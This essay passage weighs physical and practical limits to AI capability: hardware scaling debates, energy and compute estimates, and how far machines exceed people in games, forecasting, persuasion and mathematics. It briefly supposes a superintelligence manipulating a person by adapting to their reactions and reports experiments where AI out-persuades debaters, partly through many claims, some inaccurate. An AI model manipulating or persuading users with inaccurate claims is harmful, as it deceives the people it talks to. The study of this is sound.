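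Sensitivity to small changes can even make steering easier. In the early 1980s, NASA's flight controllers sent a satellite called ISEE-3 to a comet, a trip it was not designed for. They used small thruster firings and flew it past the Moon five times, and each pass greatly magnified the effect of a slight change in course. The satellite reached the comet in 1985. Its path would have been very hard to predict if no one had been controlling it, but the controllers could keep measuring its position and correcting its course.

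A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that people with a well-behaved superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The commenter also separates the claim that a superintelligence would not know everything from the claim that it could be only a little more capable than people. Chaos supports the first claim much better than the second. A good chess player doesn't know what an opponent will do in 20 moves, but keeps choosing positions that are strong against most replies. Someone who wants to manipulate a person can likewise adjust to that person's reactions without forecasting their thoughts a week ahead.

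Steering a system requires frequent observations, enough force to make a difference, and results that arrive in time to correct mistakes. An autopilot has all of these. Nobody has the force to steer a hurricane, and a government that needs ten years to find out whether a policy worked can correct it only about ten times in a century.

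## How much of the physical room engineers can reach

The laws of physics allow far better computers than today's, but we can't work out from them how much better engineers can make computers, or how soon. Published estimates differ enormously. In March 2025 Forethought, a research organization, estimated that effective compute for AI could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude using only the energy available on Earth. In December 2025 an expert on efficient AI estimated that the present way of improving AI would keep working for one or two more years.

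### One or two more years

The short forecast comes from the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* by Dettmers (2025), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though Dettmers thinks the term should cover physical work too.

Dettmers points out that a chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and that fetching takes longer from farther away. Designers therefore put a small memory beside the calculating circuits and larger ones farther off. The larger memories use the same technology but are slower because of the distance. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient, but fetching only somewhat more efficient. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but no memory could supply it with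 numbers fast enough.

He also argues that GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. Since then, he says, the gains have come from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and numbers stored in fewer bits. A chip can handle roughly twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, and twice as many again at 4 bits. Numbers can't get much shorter, since two more halvings would leave one bit each. Dettmers, who has researched these formats, says that any further change will trade one advantage for another. He expects the gains from connecting chips better to run out in 2026 or 2027.

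Finally, Dettmers argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, which developers could afford only while chips were improving exponentially too. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a training run cost $500 million and chips got no cheaper, growth at that rate would raise the price to $12.5 billion after two years and $1.6 trillion after five. Dettmers is right that nobody could keep this up for long. But several companies could afford $12.5 billion, so cost needn't stop this growth within two years, and the limit it would eventually impose is financial rather than physical.

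Dettmers thinks better software won't help much, because the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is already close to physically optimal. It combines the simplest way to process nearby information with the simplest way to gather distant information. He doesn't calculate the optimum, though, so we can't check how close the transformer is. He concludes that a superintelligence would fill gaps in what machines can do but wouldn't extend the frontier.

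### Chips that wait for data

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, soon replied with a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that the figure is often below 10% when a finished model answers users.

Dettmers could accept those numbers, since his argument implies that chips will spend much of their time waiting for data. The disagreement is about how much of that waiting better software could avoid. Meta reported using about 40% of its chips' capacity to train Llama 3.1, so 20% is not a ceiling. But that model used all its parameters for every token, while the models Fu mentions use only a few at a time. This saves arithmetic but requires more communication per calculation.

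Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that 4-bit training was 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training for a model with 405 billion parameters. Training in a rival 4-bit format took 36% more text than training in NVIDIA's format to reach the same loss.

Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would give only a fivefold gain. Combined with the gain from 4-bit training, that makes a factor of 9.5. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, that growth would use up the combined gain in about 17 months. Fu's reply therefore gives good reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show that Dettmers is wrong about what happens afterward.

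Fu's other point was that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so their performance didn't reflect what the newest chips would make possible. Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026, and the notes to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) list usefulness and wide adoption as points of agreement. That month, Dettmers also advised people to let AI write more than 90% of their code and text.

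### Two hundred times less energy

We can also test the claim that chips are nearly finished by estimating how good they could get. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, did this for the energy use of conventional chips. Nearly all of that energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per meter × voltage²)

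A switch has to hold its state against random heat, so Ho and colleagues assume it uses roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. They also assume that one 4-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches and an equal number of wires, which are 12.5 to 190 nanometers long and operate at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

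NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip when the estimate was made, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much work as multiplying 4-bit numbers, so the limit for 16-bit operations is about 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. The estimate is rough, with a range of 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

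The H100 came out in 2022, so newer chips have already used some of this room. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

Dettmers was writing about what a chip can do for its price, so this doesn't refute him. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Free electricity would have cut the total by only 9%. Chips could therefore keep getting more energy-efficient for decades without giving buyers much more computation for their money. Energy efficiency matters more to a developer who has the money but can't get enough power.

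The 207-fold estimate also leaves out reversible, analog and optical computing, as well as chips that calculate inside the memory. Calculating in memory addresses the problem Dettmers describes, because data would travel a much shorter distance.

### How large a training run can get

Moving data between chips is a further problem, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated when it would stop training runs from growing. The simplest way to share the work is to give every chip a copy of the model and a different part of the text. Each chip works out how the parameters should change, and the chips then add up their results so that all the copies stay the same. To add one number across N chips, each chip must receive on average:

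2(N − 1)/N numbers

That is 1 for two chips and almost 2 for a thousand, so adding chips beyond a thousand hardly changes how much data each one must receive. But each chip does less arithmetic as more chips divide the same text. If each update uses 4 million tokens, each of 1,000 chips does about 6,000 multiplications for every number it receives. With 100,000 chips, each does only about 60 and may spend much of its time waiting for data.

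Developers also split up the model, but the chips then have to communicate too. They could give the chips more to do by using more text for each update, though past a certain amount the extra text improves the update very little. Each update has to wait for the one before it. A three-month run lasts about 8 million seconds, so if it needed 10 million updates, it would have to finish each in under 0.8 seconds, however many chips it had.

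Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with ordinary connections between chips, three-month training runs would start to waste a lot of computing capacity at about 10^28 FLOP. Faster connections, already available in 2024, would raise this to about 10^30. Above about 10^31 FLOP, delays would make a three-month run impossible. They consider these figures optimistic for present methods, but say that using much more data per update, or models with fewer and wider layers, could permit much larger runs.

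The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The impossible size, 10^31 FLOP, is 20,000 times that. If runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027 and 10^31 in 2031. Dettmers may therefore be right that growth gets harder within the two years he gives, but on these figures growth would remain possible for several years after that.

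Electricity and text may run short sooner. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest constraint. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

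That much text could support a very large run. The language model Chinchilla learned from 20 tokens for each parameter, and at that ratio 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token:

6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP

This is more than 50 times Grok 4's training run, and it doesn't require using any text twice. Developers can also repeat text a few times or let models practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

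### A pause that looks like a limit

Dettmers's two years end in December 2027, so his forecast is still open, and the evidence so far is ambiguous. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, a year-old model, as the largest known. Fivefold growth over that year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers had either stopped making larger runs or stopped disclosing their size.

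The second explanation is quite possible. There may be no public estimate of the compute used to train the latest closed models, including GPT-6. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record to August 2026 from Epoch AI's database and describes the growth as still exponential, but warns that recent estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but not how much of it went into any one model.

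Growth in the supply of very large sites has paused. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of posts by Epoch AI, predicts that no data center will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects growth to return to its earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when new sites open.

The gap falls within Dettmers's two years, so someone who saw the largest runs level off in 2026 and 2027 might conclude that he had been right about physics, when the builders just hadn't finished the new sites. An engineering pause would end once someone supplied what was missing, such as a building, a power line or a better connection between chips, but a physical limit would remain after the new sites opened. There would be evidence of a physical limit if energy per operation stopped falling even though manufacturers kept trying new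 designs, or if larger sites could no longer complete larger runs.

A developer can also grow without any new chips by using a larger share of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Taking over all the remaining capacity would have given OpenAI about seven to ten times as much as it had, but the other users would have been unlikely to give up their shares.

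Dettmers also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau in capability. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 would be strong evidence against a plateau if it holds up. But it wouldn't show that larger training runs caused the improvement, because better software could have had the same effect.

### Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude

Forethought estimated the distance to physical limits and deliberately left out money, regulation and other human constraints. Its total is the sum of separate estimates for chips, chip production and software.

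Forethought estimates that chips could become about two orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, based on Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate, or about six if they reached the Landauer limit. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures. If each FLOP needs 10 erasures, that allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^13 for chips in 2025. If each FLOP needs 3,000 erasures, as one estimate for present circuits suggests, the possible gain falls to 4 orders of magnitude. Conventional chips also use 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit or more on each bit to keep it reliable, which reduces the gain to 3 or 2 orders of magnitude.

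The estimate for chip production is really about energy. Data centers use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10% to 20% of that, so AI's share is between 0.1% and 0.3%. Forethought thinks this could perhaps rise a hundredfold. It then adds a 3,000-fold increase in the energy that the world economy captures, from solar power on Earth:

100 × 3,000 = 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude

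The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Three thousand times that would be about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Physics allows this, but it would mean covering much of the Earth's surface with solar panels. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would add another nine orders of magnitude. The hundredfold increase in AI's share is far easier to imagine, though even that would give AI 10% to 30% of present electricity.

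The largest figure, about 12 orders of magnitude, is for software and comes from comparing a machine with a person. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought put GPT-6's training at 10^29 FLOP by assuming that training would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 used each computation as well as a person does, people would be learning with five orders of magnitude less computation.

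Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do, using an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and their teaching material could be much better. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

A run of 10^29 FLOP is 200 times larger than any on public record. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 instead, the gap between machine and person shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint for software falls to just under 10. The answer also depends on how much computation the brain does, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude:

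| Brain's computing power | Thirty years of learning | Gap from 10^29 FLOP | Gap from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 7 orders of magnitude | 4.7 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 5 | 2.7 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 0.7 |

The smaller gap may not be closer to the truth. If Grok 4 was less capable than an educated adult, it would have needed more computation to match one, so people's efficiency advantage was larger than 2.7 orders of magnitude. Counting only a lifetime of learning leaves out what evolution had already built into the brain, but that inheritance must be compact because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information.

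Most of the software estimate now rests on the additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which nobody has measured. A human brain can produce an adult mind with a lifetime's computation, but there is no evidence that a ten-billionth of that would be enough. At 10^14 FLOP, an H100 could train a mind equivalent to an adult's in a tenth of a second, which is hard to believe. At 10^20 FLOP, the other end of the range, it would take about a day. Forethought calls its note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

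We can replace each of its figures with a more cautious one:

| Source of growth | Forethought | More cautious | Reason for the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10 | Grok 4's run instead of 10^29 FLOP |
| Chips | 6 | 2 | Conventional chips only |
| Chip production | 5 | 2 | A larger share of present electricity, and no new supply |
| Total orders of magnitude | 23 | 14 | |

Much of this room could take a long time to use. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better software halves the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, an improvement of ten orders of magnitude would take about 22 years. AI systems that do AI research might speed this up, as Forethought envisaged, but diminishing returns might slow it down.

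Dettmers and Forethought can both be partly right, since growth can become much harder in 2027 while most of the physical room is still unused. They disagree most clearly about software, but even there they are measuring different things. Dettmers calls the transformer nearly optimal because it uses the hardware so well, whereas Forethought compares systems by how much they learn from each computation. A design could use the hardware very well and still learn little from each computation.

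### What a tenfold increase buys

These are orders of magnitude of computation, not intelligence. By the scaling formula that Hoffmann's team fitted, a model near Chinchilla's size that gets ten times the computation loses about 30% of the error that training can still remove. How much that helps depends on the task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system's chance of a fatal mistake at each step of a job also falls by 30% with every tenfold increase:

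| Computation | Chance of a mistake at each step | Success at a 100-step job | Success at a 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.49% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.34% | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 89% | 31% |

Tests on 100-step jobs alone would show steady but slowing progress. On the long job, the system would look useless through the first hundredfold increase in computation, then become useful over the next few orders of magnitude. Neither test gives a general rate at which ability grows with computation.

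Past models give a rough idea of how much capability extra compute adds. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training computation grew about 10,000-fold, and the models went from writing rambling paragraphs to scoring high on the bar exam. Better software added almost two orders of magnitude over the same period, assuming the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. The advance therefore took about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Another 14 would allow two more advances of that size, and 23 would allow nearly four, but only if each order of magnitude kept improving models as much as before.

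Training a model on more data might not make it much more capable. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a report on the AI news site Transformer, Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked other companies' software improvements. A single comparison between companies can't separate the effect of size from the effect of method.

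Ability can also improve with no further training. In 2024 Dettmers worked with a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model kept getting function names slightly wrong when looking them up, so he added a search for the closest existing name, and it then solved 7%. Making sure its commands always ended correctly raised this to 14%, and similar repairs raised it to 24%, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 25%.

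## What happened in fields where machines passed human skill

Computation is only an indirect guide to how much better than people machines could become. In some fields, machines have already matched or passed the best people, so we can look at how much room there was for improvement beyond human skill. The amount varies greatly between fields.

### Checkers, where people had almost reached the limit

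Checkers, also called draughts, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions.

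The best people were close to this standard. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player of the 20th century, lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. In 1992 he played 39 games against Schaeffer's program, Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. Chinook was not perfect, and a perfect program might have beaten him more often by steering toward positions where only one move avoids defeat. But even that program could not force a win against a player who made no losing mistakes, and Tinsley made very few.

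So in at least one game that people find difficult, the limit is just above the best human level. Chess has more than 10^44 possible positions and Go has more than 10^170, so there was less reason to expect that people had nearly mastered them.

### How far chess players are from perfection

The best chess engines have ratings a little above 3,600 on CCRL, a list kept by volunteers who run matches between engines. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The two scales match only roughly, but a player rated 720 points below an opponent would be expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games. Matches were already lopsided in 2005, when a computer called Hydra won five games and drew one against Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players.

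The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has estimated the rating of a perfect chess player. He compared the moves in many human games with an engine's choices, measured how the average error shrinks as ratings rise, and extended the trend to the point where the error reaches zero, at a rating of about 3,600. If that is right, the best human players are some 700 points below perfect play and engines have little left to gain. But the estimate extends the trend far beyond any human player's rating, and it depends on the engine's judgments being correct.

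The shrinking gains from extra computation also suggest that chess engines are approaching a ceiling. In 2014 a computer-chess enthusiast, Andreas Strangmüller, had an engine play thousands of games against itself, with one side getting twice as much time. Doubling the time added about 140 rating points when games lasted seconds, but only about 50 when each side had more than 20 minutes.

Ratings rise more slowly near the top partly because very strong players mostly draw. In 2020 DeepMind reported that when its program AlphaZero played itself at one second a move, about 88% of games were draws. At one minute a move, it was about 98%. Suppose an engine draws 98 games in 100 against a perfect player and loses the other two. It scores 49%, which puts it only 7 rating points behind:

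400 × log₁₀(51/49) ≈ 7

We would expect a high draw rate near the limit, but the draws don't prove that engines have reached it. Two copies of the same program could also draw because they share blind spots.

### Playing without a knight or a queen

A chess engine can also start a game without some of its pieces, which measures how far skill makes up for a shortage of resources. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point and a side's full set of pieces, excluding the king, is worth 39. Giving up a knight, worth 3 points, removes 8% of that total, and giving up a queen, worth 9, removes 23%.

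In 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, giving him a small advantage in material or extra moves each time. Nakamura drew three and lost one. A knight was still too large a handicap in 2020, when Komodo started six fast games without one against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a free engine, have trained versions of it for games in which it starts without one of its pieces. The version that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. The version that starts without its queen beats most club players at the same speed. People do better in slower games, where they have time to avoid mistakes.

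An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts a knight down, it evaluates every line as losing and has little basis for choosing among them. The special versions succeeded because they had learned which positions lead weaker players to make mistakes. A program designed only for perfect play might do worse. But even a perfect player couldn't win with only a king, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate.

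### How many stones from God

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, each trying to surround more territory. A weaker player can start with a handicap of two or more stones already on the board. Long before machines could play well, professionals used these handicaps to guess how far they were from perfect play. A passage from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, discussed online in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), reports that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional wouldn't bet his life against God without four stones. If those are amateur ranks, which are about one stone apart, the first estimate is about three stones.

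According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the Go programs Zen and Crazy Stone needed a head start of four or five stones to beat professionals of the highest rank. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat the European champion 5–0 without a head start in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016.

Since then, professionals have taken handicaps from machines. In December 2019, Lee played the Korean program HanDol with two stones, the smallest handicap in normal use. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) records that Lee unexpectedly won the first game. He then lost a game with no handicap and another with two stones. In July 2026, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo took two stones against a stronger program, KataGo. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, according to Lantz in *Go Lives*.

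A two-stone handicap amounts to only roughly one extra move, because White moves next. Live in the Future puts its value at about 18 points of territory. The same site reports that Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. With more time, KataGo would probably have played better.

The best human Go player therefore seems to be about two stones weaker than a program that moves quickly. A perfect player would presumably be somewhat stronger than the program, so professionals' old guess that they were three or four stones short of perfect play still looks reasonable.

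A gap of two or three stones is small as a share of the board, but the stronger player wins nearly every even game. BobMyers understands the American rating system to assume that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games and a player two stones stronger wins 97%, though he thinks this seems high. An 83% win rate means odds of about 5 to 1. If each stone multiplies the odds by 5, a player three stones stronger has odds of about 125 to 1 and wins more than 99% of the time. People could therefore seem to have nearly mastered Go if judged only by the handicap, but seem hopeless if judged only by even games.

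A program that exploits human mistakes may be harder for people to beat than a perfect player. In the forum thread *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019), one player expected that a program trained on the typical mistakes of professionals could give them more stones than a perfect player could. He suggested that professionals might need four stones against God, the perfect player, and six against the Devil, the program trained on their mistakes. In another thread, *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, players discuss games in which people lost with five stones and won with four against a program that seemed to rely on trick moves. That would fit the idea, although one player in the thread thought the people had played the five-stone games unprofessionally.

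KataGo is some way from perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites programs trained solely to exploit its weaknesses, which beat it in more than 97% of games even when it searched ahead a little. They win by capturing a large group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. A system can be far better than people in ordinary play and still have a weakness that a person can exploit.

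### A prediction about forecasting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology that may steadily improve, think chess is a misleading guide to other work. In 2025, they argued that machines win at chess because they are fast, and that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. They said that in many of those areas, much of the error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit.

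They therefore predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

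Forecasting has no perfect player to measure against. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, then:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the p(1 − p) part. For an event with a true chance of 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. Nobody knows the true chances of real events, so we can't tell from a score how much of the error a better forecaster could have avoided.

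*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which collects new questions about future events every day. The answers don't exist when the forecasters reply, so no model can have memorized them. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* If the superforecasters' probabilities had been perfect, the 0.02 difference would mean that the model's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

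The gap then closed quickly. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that outside teams' systems soon took second and third place behind the superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, a difference as large as the one observed could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.41). The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for calling them equal to the superforecasters.

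The comparison has a serious flaw, which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters last made predictions for the institute in 2024, and it estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures the machines against a snapshot of human performance. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

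About half of the test may also measure something other than foresight, because ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows entrants the current price, which is itself a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price they were shown, and that none had beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came close. These results would make sense if market prices were near the limit of what anyone could know, or if forecasters mostly copied them.

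The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better test, because people and machines answer the same new questions at the same time. Its team of ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, competes against a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series:

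| Period | Bot team's average score per question | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

One team could be slightly but consistently better without Metaculus being able to tell. The Pros answered 99 questions in the spring, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

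Individual results are mixed. On a summer leaderboard that ranks each Pro and bot separately, Pros took the top four places. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Its developer had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Because the Cup is open to anyone, winning it doesn't show that the AI would beat a trained team.

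Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since machines have matched trained teams without clearly beating them. These tests also cover much more than geopolitics, including share prices and Tesla's deliveries. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, but "falsified" is premature for forecasting.

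Machines would reach parity with people either if people were at the limit or if machines were about to overtake them, so parity alone doesn't show which is true. The bots went from 20 points behind to level in about a year. If they stay level for several more years while their underlying models keep improving, that would suggest a shared limit.

Earlier research on people is a reason to be cautious about declaring a limit on forecasting. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Anyone who had tested only ordinary forecasters might have concluded that their remaining error could not be reduced. A developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If that was skill, Kalshi's prices were much less accurate than they could have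 been, but with so many bettors, a few will be extraordinarily lucky.

### A prediction about persuasion

Machines have done better against people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

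The human persuaders had every encouragement to do well. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These were the average changes in agreement compared with the control group:

| Persuader | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
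| Winners of a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 12.9 |

Debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They did slightly better with coaching, but the difference could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's ability separately, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored higher than the AI. The AI persuaded 48% of the participants who had opposed the proposal, while the various groups of people persuaded 24% to 34%.

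The AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

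At the same pace, the AI was no more persuasive than the best people, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main human disadvantage is speed. But the result undermines their claim that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Speed accounted for the AI's whole lead, and nobody would slow the AI down outside an experiment.

The prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

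Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They said it showed little about dangerous persuasion because people often give to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to donations of £1, so the experiment doesn't refute their prediction. To test it directly, researchers would have to try to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. But the experiment does refute the broader idea that trained persuaders are already near the limit in typed conversations with strangers.

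The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Someone who wanted lasting influence would need repeated conversations, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of those would accumulate. They also don't show how well an AI would persuade people compared with a friend or doctor they already trusted.

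### Full marks in mathematics

AI systems can quickly reach the top of a test's scale, as happened in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing only one. It later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

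A full score shows where the test stops. Suppose one system can just manage the hardest of the 43 problems, and another could solve problems a thousand times harder. Both get full marks, and the test can't tell them apart. It can't even show that either is perfect at problems of this difficulty. A system that solves 93% of such problems has about a 4% chance of getting 43 out of 43:

0.93^43 ≈ 0.04

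Errors in a test can also create a false ceiling. In June 2026, Epoch AI's audit corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Before that, a perfect mathematician could have lost marks for correct answers, and an observer might have mistaken the resulting plateau for a limit on ability.

Schaeffer's proof covers every move an opponent could make in checkers, so a top score there is the highest the game allows. The top score on FrontierMath depends instead on the hardest problems that the people who wrote it thought of and could answer.

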